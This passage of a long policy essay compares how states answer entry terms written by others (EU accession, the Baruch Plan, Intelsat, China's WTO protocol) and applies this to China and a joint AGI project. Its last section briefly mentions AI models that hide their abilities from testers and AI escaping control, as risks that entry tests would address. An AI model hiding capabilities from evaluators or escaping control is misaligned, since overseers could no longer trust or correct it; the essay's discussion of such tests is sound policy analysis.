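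The clause should expire on a date set in the treaty, and any suspension should end once the country has corrected the breach. But an expiry date that is fair to Montenegro may be too early for the existing members. If the 2004 treaty had contained a 15-year clause, it would have lapsed in May 2019, less than eight months after the European Parliament triggered Article 7 against Hungary. A ten-year clause would have lapsed in 2014, a year before Poland's nationalists won power and began weakening its courts. The members could have extended it, but few of them were worried about Poland then. An easier procedure might have led the EU to act against Hungary sooner, and 15 years could then have been enough. Even so, a patient government could wait for the clause to expire.

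**Equal application.** Applying the same rules to everyone permanently would remove the last problem. It would also answer the charge of a double standard. Hungary and Poland backslid after years as members, which suggests that passing the entrance test long ago does not guarantee good conduct. Defenders of the clause can say that the EU knows less about how a new member will behave. That is a good reason to monitor new members more closely, but it hardly justifies a different penalty for the same proven breach.

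The main obstacle to changing Article 7 is that every member must consent, including any that expect to be its next target. An accession treaty also needs unanimity, but members find it easier to agree on a restriction that will apply only to the newcomer. They could partly offset this unequal treatment by promising to end Montenegro's clause early if they ever reformed Article 7 for everyone.

Another option is to apply the pressure before a country joins. Croatia's accession treaty let the EU monitor the country after signature and postpone its entry if it fell seriously short. Marović and Barbullushi credit the threat of postponement with late reforms to judicial cooperation and the fight against corruption. This creates no inequality between members, because the country hasn't joined yet. But the threat ends on the day of entry, and Croatia's reforms slowed afterwards.

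## How large powers have answered entry terms written by others

Montenegro has no comparable alternative to the EU, so it is a poor guide to what a large power would do. The Soviet Union, Russia and China have all had offers to join arrangements that other states designed. They refused three of the four offers discussed here and accepted the one whose terms were the most openly discriminatory.

### Mukherjee's theory of status

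Mukherjee (2022), in *Ascending Order*, asks why rising powers sometimes challenge an international order that helps them grow, and at other times support one that holds them back. He assumes that a rising power wants the established great powers to recognise it as an equal, as well as wealth and security. LSE's *Rising powers and their desire for status* compares a rising power to a successful professional who makes sacrifices to join a prestigious club and expects equal treatment and a chance to lead in return.

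Two features of an institution matter most in this theory, Mukherjee explains in LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023). The first is openness, or how easily a newcomer can become one of the institution's leaders. The International Monetary Fund is fairly open because its votes depend on economic weight, while no country can earn a new permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The second is procedural fairness, or whether the institution treats the rising power as it treats the great powers. The theory predicts that a rising power will cooperate with an open and fair institution even when this leaves it somewhat worse off materially, try to reform one that is only partly open or fair, and protest against or undermine one that is neither.

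Mukherjee tested this on the United States and the laws of naval war in the nineteenth century, Japan and naval arms control between the world wars, and India and nuclear non-proliferation in the early Cold War. In each case he followed one country over time, so the country and the issue stayed the same while the institution changed. In 1922, Japan agreed to limit its battleship tonnage to 60% of the American or British level. India refused to sign the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let only five countries keep nuclear weapons, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974.

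Both decisions also have material explanations. Japan's navy was taking up about a third of the government's budget, and the United States could have outbuilt it. India had lost a war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club* connects Japan's departure from the League of Nations in the 1930s with the country's growing militarism. Status may have mattered in all these cases, but it is hard to say how much.

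### Schneider and Urpelainen's model of unanimity

Powerful states often let every member vote on a new entrant, even though a weak member can then demand something in return for its consent. *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations* (Schneider 2011) describes how EU members that expect to lose from enlargement can threaten to block it to get more for themselves. People usually explain unanimity as trading some of an institution's effectiveness for legitimacy.

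*Accession Rules for International Institutions* (Schneider and Urpelainen 2012) uses a formal model to show that this trade-off can disappear when membership is very valuable to the applicant and the applicant doesn't know how stubborn the weak members are. To be safe, the applicant then reforms more than it may need to, which benefits the powerful members too.

As an illustration, suppose a modest reform places a burden of 10 on the applicant and has a 60% chance of satisfying every member, while a thorough reform places a burden of 40 and is certain to satisfy them.

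| Value of membership | Expected result of modest reform | Result of thorough reform | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 − 10 = 50 | 100 − 40 = 60 | Thorough reform |
| 50 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 50 − 40 = 10 | Modest reform |
| 15 | 9 − 10 = −1 | 15 − 40 = −25 | Stay out |

So a rule that leads a small, eager applicant to reform thoroughly will lead one with good alternatives to reform less, and may deter it from joining. In an earlier version of the paper, Schneider and Urpelainen found their predictions consistent with the growth of the World Trade Organization, the EU and NATO. Most countries that joined those bodies probably belonged in the top row.

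Playing safe works only if the applicant believes that thorough reform will be enough, and North Macedonia's government now doubts this. The model also concerns reforms that make the institution work better, and a dispute over a neighbour's history textbooks is not about such reforms.

### The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented a United Nations commission with an American plan for controlling them. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium and thorium, and would inspect and license the rest. The permanent members of the Security Council would be unable to veto the punishment of violators.

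The plan would take effect in stages, with the United States releasing information and handing over control as each stage required. One of the authority's first tasks would be to locate the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after an adequate system of control, with penalties, was working. So the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States disposed of them, its scientists would still have known how to make more.

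Baruch had inherited a milder proposal from a committee led by Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that President Harry Truman refused to give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own, and that Baruch added mandatory inspections backed by sanctions.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered within five days by proposing the reverse order, banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks before discussing control. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called this "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), and said that it obscured the basic issue of inspection. Gromyko formally rejected the main American proposals on 24 July. According to Papers Past's *Russia Rejects Plan*, a newspaper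 report from that week, his reasons were that an independent authority would violate the UN Charter and national sovereignty, and that the Soviet Union was determined to keep its veto. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy* reports that he said a week later that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection.

On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), lists Gromyko's objections, including that the veto proposals amounted to rewriting the Charter. Under the proposals, according to an extract held by the National Library of New Zealand, no government could obstruct inspection by veto "or otherwise".

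Gromyko stated the Soviet complaint most clearly in March 1947, when he told the Security Council that the authority's majority might make one-sided decisions and that the Soviet Union could not count on its goodwill (Wanganui Chronicle, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, 1947). He would not hand his country's economy over to such a body. The commission's vote two months earlier suggests that he was right to expect a majority against the Soviet Union.

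But better voting rules would probably not have changed Stalin's mind. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces documents from Stalin's files, notes that he had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. He also wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their nuclear monopoly, so the proposal is not good evidence that he wanted a deal. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

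American policy also made agreement unlikely. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the US administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control by mid-1946, and that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes each made it likely. OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. Both countries continued their bomb programmes, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

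### Intelsat and Intersputnik

In August 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join, including the Soviet Union.

The founding agreement gave each country votes in proportion to its investment, which depended on its expected share of international telephone traffic. The United States began with 61%, held by Comsat, a private company that Congress had created. Countries that joined later could have no more than 17% between them, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6% (61 × 0.83). Comsat also managed the system. Few international calls went to or from the Soviet Union, so this formula would have given it very little influence.

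Soviet officials objected that an American company would control a global system and run it for profit, and they called for equal rights for all states. The Soviet Union could stay out of Intelsat because it had satellites of its own. The first successful Molniya satellite went up in April 1965, the same month as Intelsat's first. Molniya satellites also suited the country's geography because they spent most of each orbit high above the northern hemisphere. Intelsat's satellites sat over the equator and, seen from the far north, were too low in the sky to provide service there.

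In 1968 the Soviet Union and seven allies proposed Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat, and nine countries signed the agreement in Moscow in November 1971. Each member had one vote, although its contributions still depended on how much it used the system. Intersputnik remained much smaller than Intelsat, which had more than 80 members by 1973. The two systems overlapped somewhat, since the superpowers agreed in 1971 to run their emergency hotline over both an Intelsat and a Molniya link.

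Countries that had accepted Intelsat's terms later got them changed. The 1964 agreement was interim and required members to negotiate permanent arrangements within a few years. Western European governments disliked the American majority and used those talks to reduce it. The permanent agreements of 1971 limited any one member to 40% of the votes on the governing board and added an assembly in which each state had one vote. Because the rules were due to be rewritten, the poor share the Europeans accepted in 1964 was a better offer than a permanent one would have been.

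The Soviet Union later accepted voting by investment share in another satellite organisation, Inmarsat, which it helped to found in 1976 to provide communications for ships. The Soviet merchant fleet was very large, so the Soviet Union had one of the three largest shares of the votes on Inmarsat's council. It had also helped to write the rules. Better relations with the West than in 1964 may be part of the reason it accepted them. Still, it evidently did not object to weighted voting in principle when the weights favoured it.

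### Russia and the EU's neighbourhood policy

In March 2003 the European Commission published *Wider Europe*, its proposal for relations with the countries that would border the EU after the 2004 enlargement. It offered them, Russia included, "a stake in the EU's Internal Market" in return for progress on shared values and for bringing their laws closer to the EU's. Action plans would set benchmarks. Romano Prodi, then the Commission's president, had summed up the idea as sharing everything but institutions. The neighbours would adopt many EU rules without a vote on them or a promise of membership.

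Russia had already said that it didn't want such a relationship. Its official strategy towards the EU, which Vladimir Putin presented in 1999 as prime minister, ruled out any aim of accession or association. The strategy said that Russia, as a world power on two continents, should keep its "freedom to determine and implement its domestic and foreign policies". In 2004 Vladimir Chizhov, a deputy foreign minister, contrasted Russia, as a large and self-sufficient country, with smaller ones that hoped to join the EU, and said that Russia was "neither an object nor a subject" of the neighbourhood policy.

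Russia lost very little by refusing. The EU needed its oil and gas, energy prices were rising, and a partnership agreement already governed trade between them. The neighbourhood policy offered further access to the EU's market only if Russia first made extensive reforms. Even a government that did not care about status could have refused the offer.

The EU gave Russia a separate arrangement. In May 2003 the two agreed to create four "common spaces" covering the economy, internal security, external security, and research and culture. They adopted road maps two years later. The partnership was equal in form, but the road maps contained few firm commitments. Emerson called the result "the proliferation of the fuzzy". Talks on a new general agreement began in 2008 and were never finished.

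Ukraine received much the same offer and had its own reason to resent it, because it wanted membership, which the policy did not promise. It still accepted an action plan in February 2005. Ukraine had no large energy exports, its new president wanted closer ties with the West, and it hoped cooperation would eventually lead to membership. So the offer's unfairness alone can't explain why Russia refused.

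### China and the World Trade Organization

China asked in 1986 to resume its place in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and on 11 December 2001 it joined the GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization. In 1999 China's premier, Zhu Rongji, said the talks had gone on so long that negotiators' black hair had turned white.

Besides adopting the common rules, China had to accept obligations in its WTO accession protocol that most other members don't have. The trade lawyer Julia Ya Qin has called these obligations "WTO-plus".

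| Subject | What China accepted | What members normally face | When it was due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import surges | Other members could restrict a Chinese product alone if it caused "market disruption" | Restrictions normally cover all suppliers and require proof of serious injury | December 2013 |
| Anti-dumping duties | Investigators could ignore Chinese prices and costs | Investigators normally start from prices in the exporter's home market | December 2016, though members disagree about what ended |
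| Export taxes | None, except on 84 listed products | No general ban | No end date |
| Supervision | A special review every year for eight years, and a final one by the tenth | Ordinary periodic reviews | December 2011 |

The anti-dumping rule can greatly increase the duty on an export. Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than at home. Suppose a Chinese bicycle sells for $80 in both China and Europe, so there is no dumping. If European officials decide that Chinese prices are unreliable and use a price of $120 from another country instead, they will find the bicycle underpriced by $40, which can justify a duty of 50%.

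While negotiating its entry to the World Trade Organization, China complained that some countries had already treated it as a non-market economy without publishing their criteria or giving its companies a fair chance to defend themselves, according to the working party's report. When American officials published Premier Zhu Rongji's offers in April 1999, some critics within China compared them to the Twenty-One Demands that Japan had made of China in 1915.

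### Why China accepted

Chinese exporters already faced bad terms before China joined the WTO in 2001. Other countries were already using non-Chinese prices, so the protocol made an existing practice lawful for a time rather than adding a new burden. The US Congress also debated every year whether to keep normal tariffs on Chinese goods. If it had refused, the average tariff would have risen from about 4% to more than 30%. About a fifth of China's exports went to the United States, and factories in both countries had to plan for that risk. Joining the WTO ended the annual vote.

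Zhu and his allies also wanted outside commitments to help them reform loss-making state companies and open protected industries. Turkey's governing party similarly used EU conditions against the army and the courts. A reformer who already wants a policy gives up little by promising it to foreigners, though the managers and workers who lose from it may disagree.

China also got full membership at once. It could bring cases against any other member, and since the WTO normally decides by consensus, it could block changes to the rules. In July 2008 it was in the group of seven that tried to rescue the Doha round of trade talks. Mukherjee counts the WTO among the bodies that China finds relatively open and fair. That describes China's position inside the organisation reasonably well, but its accession protocol much less so. Equal voting rights and end dates for most of the special terms seem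 to have made up for unequal treatment at the start.

After China joined the WTO in 2001, its exports grew from $266 billion that year to more than $1.4 trillion in 2008, and in 2009 it became the world's largest exporter of goods. Exports were already growing before 2001, so membership didn't cause all of the increase.

### The dispute that remained

In September 2009 President Barack Obama used the special safeguard to put an extra 35% tariff on Chinese tyres. China challenged the tariff at the WTO and lost. It also lost cases over its export limits on raw materials and rare earths, partly because the ban on export taxes in its protocol did not include the environmental exceptions that other trade rules allow.

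China's treatment as a non-market economy caused a longer dispute. Under the protocol, one of the provisions allowing this treatment would expire "in any event" fifteen years after China joined. China took this to mean that other members would then have to use Chinese prices. The United States and the EU replied that the rest of the protocol still allowed them not to. On 12 December 2016, one day after the fifteen years ended, China began WTO cases against both. It had the case against the EU suspended in 2019, before any ruling. By then, the EU had written a new law that allowed similar price comparisons for any country with serious market distortions.

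The American government also became dissatisfied. The US Trade Representative told Congress in January 2018 that the United States had "erred" in supporting China's entry on terms that had failed to make it an open, market-oriented economy. Each side thinks the other failed to deliver. China bases its complaint on a clause with a date in it, while the United States relies on a general expectation about how China's economy would develop. China's complaint is easier to check, but the wording of the clause was ambiguous enough to support both readings.

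### Whether unfairness explains the refusals

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Intelsat, 1964 | Neighbourhood policy, 2003 | WTO, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Inspection first; American bombs given up later; no veto on punishment | Votes tied to traffic; American majority | EU rules without a vote or a promise of membership | Full membership with special restrictions, most of them temporary |
| Complaint | A hostile majority would run the authority | An American company would control a global system | A great power should not be treated as an applicant | Other members would discriminate against Chinese goods |
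| Outside option | Its own bomb, already under way | Its own satellites | Energy exports and an existing agreement | Trade under the threat of much higher American tariffs |
| Decision | Refused | Refused | Refused | Accepted |
| Aftermath | Arms race | Smaller rival organisation | Separate partnership with little content | Rapid export growth and long legal disputes |

How well a government could do without joining predicts its decision better than its complaints do, since all four governments complained of unfairness, including the one that joined. Moscow had a good alternative each time it refused, while China's alternative was poor, at least in trade. In 2001 China had nuclear weapons, a permanent seat on the Security Council and more than a billion people, but none of these could replace access to the American market. A large country's bargaining power therefore depends on what the talks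 are about.

Security and material interests are probably enough to explain all three refusals, but they explain less fully what Moscow did instead. The Soviet Union gave Mongolia and Cuba the same vote as itself in Intersputnik, and Russia later insisted on a partnership with the EU that looked equal but contained little. These choices make more sense if Moscow also wanted recognition, or wanted other countries to see it as the champion of equality. They fit Mukherjee's prediction that an excluded power will contest an institution's legitimacy as well as stay out of it.

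In the atomic talks, concerns about fairness are very hard to separate from concerns about security. Gromyko wanted a veto because he expected a hostile majority, and a majority that controlled nuclear plants could seriously damage his country. A state may care about its votes out of pride, for protection, or both, so evidence that a government demanded an equal say is compatible with either motive.

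How much a state can undo by leaving also matters. A WTO member can withdraw on six months' notice, so China could have gone back to roughly its old position if membership had turned out badly. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that exit clauses and veto rights help weaker states to trust a body that stronger states dominate. The Baruch Plan would have removed the Soviet veto in the field where leaving later would have been least useful, because inspectors would already have known where Soviet uranium was.

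Political alignment offers another explanation. In *Joining the Club*, Davis and Wilf (2017) studied how long countries took to apply to the GATT and the WTO and then to enter. They argue that political ties determine who joins more than gains from trade do. Members recruit friendly countries, and friendly countries are keener to join. They recount that Mexico broke off nearly finished talks with the GATT at the end of the 1970s to show its independence from the United States. Mexico was earning a great deal from oil at the time, and joined in 1986 after a debt crisis and a collapse in the oil price. The Soviet refusals of 1946 and 1964 fit this explanation well. China's entry fits less easily, because China concluded its deal with the United States only six months after American planes bombed its embassy in Belgrade.

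These four cases can't show which of these explanations is right. They are well-known examples chosen for their contrasts, and three of the four decisions were made in Moscow. The one acceptance differs from the refusals in several ways: China had a weak alternative to joining, got an equal vote, could leave easily and faced mostly temporary restrictions. Any one of these might have been decisive. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single observation, which one large shock could have changed, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Nobody can know how Stalin would have answered an offer that kept his veto and destroyed the American bombs first. Public complaints are also weak evidence, because a government that has already decided to refuse will look for a respectable reason.

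### Experiments on unfair offers

Experiments can vary how fair an offer is while keeping the material gain the same. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, so a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) combined results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and that responders rejected about 16% of offers.

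Most of those players were students. LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, recruited 102 people from policy and business who had an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. They were more likely to reject low offers than students or members of the general public, and those with more experience tended to demand more. This counts against the idea that experienced negotiators accept any offer that leaves them better off. But they may have learned that refusing a poor offer often brings a better one, and refused out of habit even though this game had only one round.

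The size of the gain matters a good deal to whether a party accepts another's terms. Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, ran the ultimatum game in villages in northeast India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours' pay. Rejections became rarer as the sums grew, and at the highest stakes only one responder in 24 refused. China seems to have had much more to gain from its choice in 2001 than Russia did from its choice in 2003.

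People also care who made the offer. In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995), Sally Blount asked students for the smallest share of $10 they would accept. On average, they wanted about $2.90 if another player chose the split and kept the rest, but about $1.20 if a random draw set it. A government may accept a poor share from a neutral formula more readily than from a rival that profits from it. Intelsat's formula was formally neutral, but the Americans had helped to choose it and it gave them a majority.

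The experiments make it plausible that officials will give up some gain to avoid an unfair deal, especially when the gain is small and the other side wrote the terms. But the players couldn't lose a war, didn't answer to voters and couldn't build a rival satellite system, so the experiments can't show how much a government would give up when its security is at stake.

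## How a peer rival might judge graded entry to a joint AI project

Several proposals for developing advanced AI jointly would start with the United States and its allies and deal with rivals later. They differ in what a late entrant would have to give up and how much say it would get.

### Proposals that start with allies

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known proposal in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies, an "entente", to secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, and slow its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to stay militarily superior, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up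 the contest and taking the same bargain.

Amodei's plan offers a rival the benefits of AI and asks it to stop competing. As in Gruber's theory of go-it-alone power, the members' progress makes staying out worse for the rival, but Amodei adds deliberate pressure through chip controls and military strength. Critics in the West have already called this domination. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reported that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and argued that it would harm American national security. The American magazine Current Affairs objected to the view that good democracies must stop bad autocracies.

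The plan in *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to promote peaceful uses and limit the risks. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI and share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also stop non-members from undermining these commitments, using measures such as chip export controls. A rival that joined would have to accept regulation that others had designed, but the other members would be subject to it too.

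Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has proposed a more detailed design for a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. People often compare such a project to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the satellite organisation Intelsat is a useful alternative model because AGI would have mainly commercial uses.

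Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* includes a draft treaty under which a small group of democracies would found the project. Each country's votes would depend on its share of the equity, with the United States holding 52%. Nobody would train the most advanced models outside the project. On this view, most of the gains come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

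With 52% of the votes, the United States could win any decision that needed a simple majority and block any that needed two thirds. China would be bargaining for part of the other 48%. But the design is meant to avoid locking in major decisions, so China might hope to renegotiate its share later, as Western Europe did with Intelsat.

The US government has tried sorting countries into tiers, though for buying chips rather than for joining a project. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let some countries import advanced AI chips freely, capped shipments to others and aimed to keep the chips out of China. The next administration withdrew it in May 2025. Nury Turkel notes in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that even Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, NATO allies placed in the second tier, had voiced concern. Given their reaction, a rival great power is unlikely to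 be content in the lowest tier.

### China's stated principles

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the government's position in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a year before Amodei's essay. The initiative claims equal rights to develop and use AI for all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. A coalition of democracies that restricted chip exports would conflict with all of these principles.

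Later Chinese statements use much the same language as critics of EU accession. Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a United Nations meeting that all countries are entitled to take part in decisions about AI "on an equal footing", and that AI must not become "an instrument of hegemony" (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) calls AI an "international public good", which is hard to reconcile with a project that divides ownership among its founders. President Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and objected to countries that put their own security above that of others (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026).

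The conflict with Forethought's design is about more than votes. If every country has a right to develop AI, a project that stops outsiders from doing so violates that right, however fairly it treats its members. China might accept such a monopoly if it helped run the project from the start, because it would then have chosen to limit its own freedom.

China and the founders are closer on the content of safety rules. China's 2023 initiative calls for testing according to risk and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. In his July 2026 speech, Xi mentioned the danger of losing control of AI. Rebecca Arcesati calls this his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically, in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University project's collection of comments on the speech. She warns that "control" can also mean political control or a preference for Chinese technology. Xiaomeng Lu, in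 the same collection, thinks that China's leaders take safety more seriously now that Chinese models are nearing the frontier, and sees it as a rare subject on which China and the United States may be starting to want the same things. If China objected to a safety rule, its main reason could therefore be that others wrote it.

These texts show which complaints China would make in public, but they are weaker evidence of what it would accept. China wrote them for a large audience of developing countries, not in response to an actual offer. China also complained of unfair treatment before it joined the World Trade Organization, but it then accepted special restrictions.

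### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. A year later 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that followed at the end of July, including Vietnam and Iran.

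China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, in a decision published by Beijing Daily (2026). Three days later, the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to do so and that there were now 38 founding members. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it then still needed two more.

According to the legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), any state may apply to join WAICO, the agreement sets no criteria for membership, and the organisation's council decides on applications. The council needs two thirds of the members for a quorum. It must try to reach consensus, but if that fails it can decide by two thirds of the members present and voting. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of them could pass a decision, even if China voted against it. A member can leave on a year's notice.

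China has agreed to an organisation in which it has no formal veto, which seems to count against the idea that great powers always insist on one. But China chose the members' first meeting place, wrote much of the agenda and can expect most members to be friendly. In a project founded by American allies, it could expect the kind of hostile majority that Gromyko feared in 1946.

China's officials may not object to graded entry in itself. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, published a commentary praising the "tiered and phased membership pathway" planned for WAICO, an organization that China had designed. The pathway would reward commitment to shared standards, though Magliveras describes nothing like it in the final agreement.

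WAICO cannot replace a project that builds frontier AI. It deals only with civilian uses, and its functions include training, common standards and matching the supply of AI with demand. Alongside it, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from a Slovak think tank, Veronika Blablová suggests that WAICO mostly brings existing activities into one organization. In the same collection, Michael Caster sees it as a way to make China's state-centred approach to AI seem normal, a criticism close to the charge of hegemony but directed at China.

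WAICO could affect a joint AI project mainly by attracting third countries. Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, thinks it may appeal to governments priced out of American models and "wary of being rule-takers in institutions they didn't build". She doubts that it will gain much support until a broader range of countries signs. Serbia and Georgia, whose EU accession has stalled, have already signed. That doesn't show they joined out of resentment, since membership requires little of them and doesn't stop them from pursuing other partnerships.

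### Clauses that China might reject

No government has offered China graded entry to a joint AI project. Any prediction of its answer rests on analogy, with EU candidates that are far weaker and with a handful of large powers that faced very different choices. To make the analogy concrete, suppose that the founders offered three stages:

1. China adopts the project's safety rules and declares its large data centres. In return it can use the project's models for medicine and science.
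2. Inspectors enter the data centres, and China stops training its most advanced models alone. In return it gets more chips.
3. China becomes a full member, with votes, a share of the revenue and access to the weights of the project's models. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.)

Chinese officials could object to the first stage because the founders wrote the safety rules without China. Many such rules would be easy to defend, since the founders would have to follow them too and an AI that escapes control is dangerous in any country. But a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models could do far more damage to Chinese companies than to American ones, even if it were good safety policy. Alicia García Herrero of the bank Natixis explains in CEIAS's collection that Chinese companies have released increasingly capable models with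 open weights, while the leading American companies charge high prices for access to closed ones. If the founders adopted the ban just before inviting China, it would closely resemble the fisheries policy of 1970.

China could charge that inspection before access is an imposition. The founders can reasonably ask to inspect a data centre before they share dangerous technology with its owner. But they would also be restricting China's chips, and in Forethought's design they would aim to stop anyone else from building AGI. If China accepted inspection because the founders had removed its alternatives, the founders would share the blame for its lack of choice. Calling the deal a pure offer would also be misleading, because refusing it would leave China worse off than if the project had never existed.

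China could accuse the founders of moving the goalposts if, after it passed the second stage, they also required proof that its models don't hide their abilities from testers. But the project can't promise to keep the same tests for years, because researchers keep discovering new risks. The new requirement would be fair if the founders' own models had to meet it by the same date and if it didn't reopen stages that China had completed. China could reasonably call it a double standard if only Chinese models had to meet it.

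If Japan were a founder with a veto, it could refuse to let China advance until the two countries settled their dispute over the islands that Japan calls the Senkakus and China calls the Diaoyu, even though the dispute has nothing to do with whether Chinese data centres are safe. North Macedonia had little choice but to negotiate with the neighbours that blocked it, but China could give up on joining. Taiwan would be an even harder case, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and China regards it as Chinese territory. A founder could make acceptance of Taiwan's participation a condition of progress, or China could make Taiwan's exclusion a condition of joining.

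Finally, China might complete all three stages and still have little influence. Under weighted voting, it could hold a large share of the votes without ever being able to outvote the United States. The founders could reply that they paid for the project and took the early risks. That is a good reason to give them more of the revenue, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone how to use a technology that could determine every country's security.

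### A model of the decision

A simple model shows when objections like these might change a government's decision. All the numbers are invented. Full entry is worth 100, the early benefits are worth 10, and compliance costs 20. The government also loses 10 in status by accepting terms that others wrote. Let *p* be its chance of reaching full entry. Then joining is worth

10 + 100*p* − 20 − 10 = 100*p* − 20.

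A government joins if 100*p* − 20 is at least as much as its outside option, meaning what it can expect if it refuses. A small state might have an outside option of 5, so it joins if *p* is at least 0.25. A peer rival with its own AI programme might have an outside option of 60, so it needs a *p* of at least 0.8.

Now suppose there are three stages and the government has a 90% chance of passing each one. Its chance of passing them all is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

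| Applicant | Outside option | Lowest acceptable *p* | Worth of joining at *p* = 0.73 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state | 5 | 0.25 | 53 | Joins |
| Peer rival | 60 | 0.80 | 53 | Refuses |
| Peer rival with no loss of status | 60 | 0.70 | 63 | Joins |
| Peer rival whose final rights are worth only 70 | 60 | None | 31 | Refuses |

The small state and the peer rival face the same terms and odds but make opposite choices. The peer would also accept two stages at 90% each, because its chance of passing both would be 81%. Each extra stage lets the founders check on their rival again, but it also adds a point at which the rival could fail or be vetoed.

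Restricting the peer's final rights has a different effect from adding a stage. If full membership is worth only 70, joining is worth at most 50 even when entry is certain. No promise about the process, including a guarantee of fair procedures, can then persuade the peer to accept. Removing the status loss as well would barely help, because the peer would accept only if entry were certain.

Perceived unfairness has a limited effect in the model. At a *p* of 0.73, the loss of status changes the decision only if the outside option is between about 53 and 63. A government with a worse alternative joins and complains, as China did with the WTO, and one with a better alternative refuses even respectful terms. Mukherjee's theory suggests that status could be worth much more than 10 to a rising power, which would widen this range, but nobody has measured how much it is worth.

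### China's outside option in late 2026

China's real outside option is its own AI industry, which has become much stronger. Lu describes Chinese models as approaching the frontier, and García Herrero says the same of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that by 3 December K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led all open-weight models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best American models, which are closed, were still some months ahead. American companies also had stronger unreleased models, so the gap was probably larger than it looked.

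A gap of months matters little if progress is steady, because China can have today's best American abilities next year and has little reason to accept inspectors to get them sooner. But AI already does a growing share of AI research. If that speeds up the leader, a few months could become a lead that China can't close, and staying out of the project would then be a much worse option than it appears from China's current models. China's government would have to judge which of these to expect before it could know.

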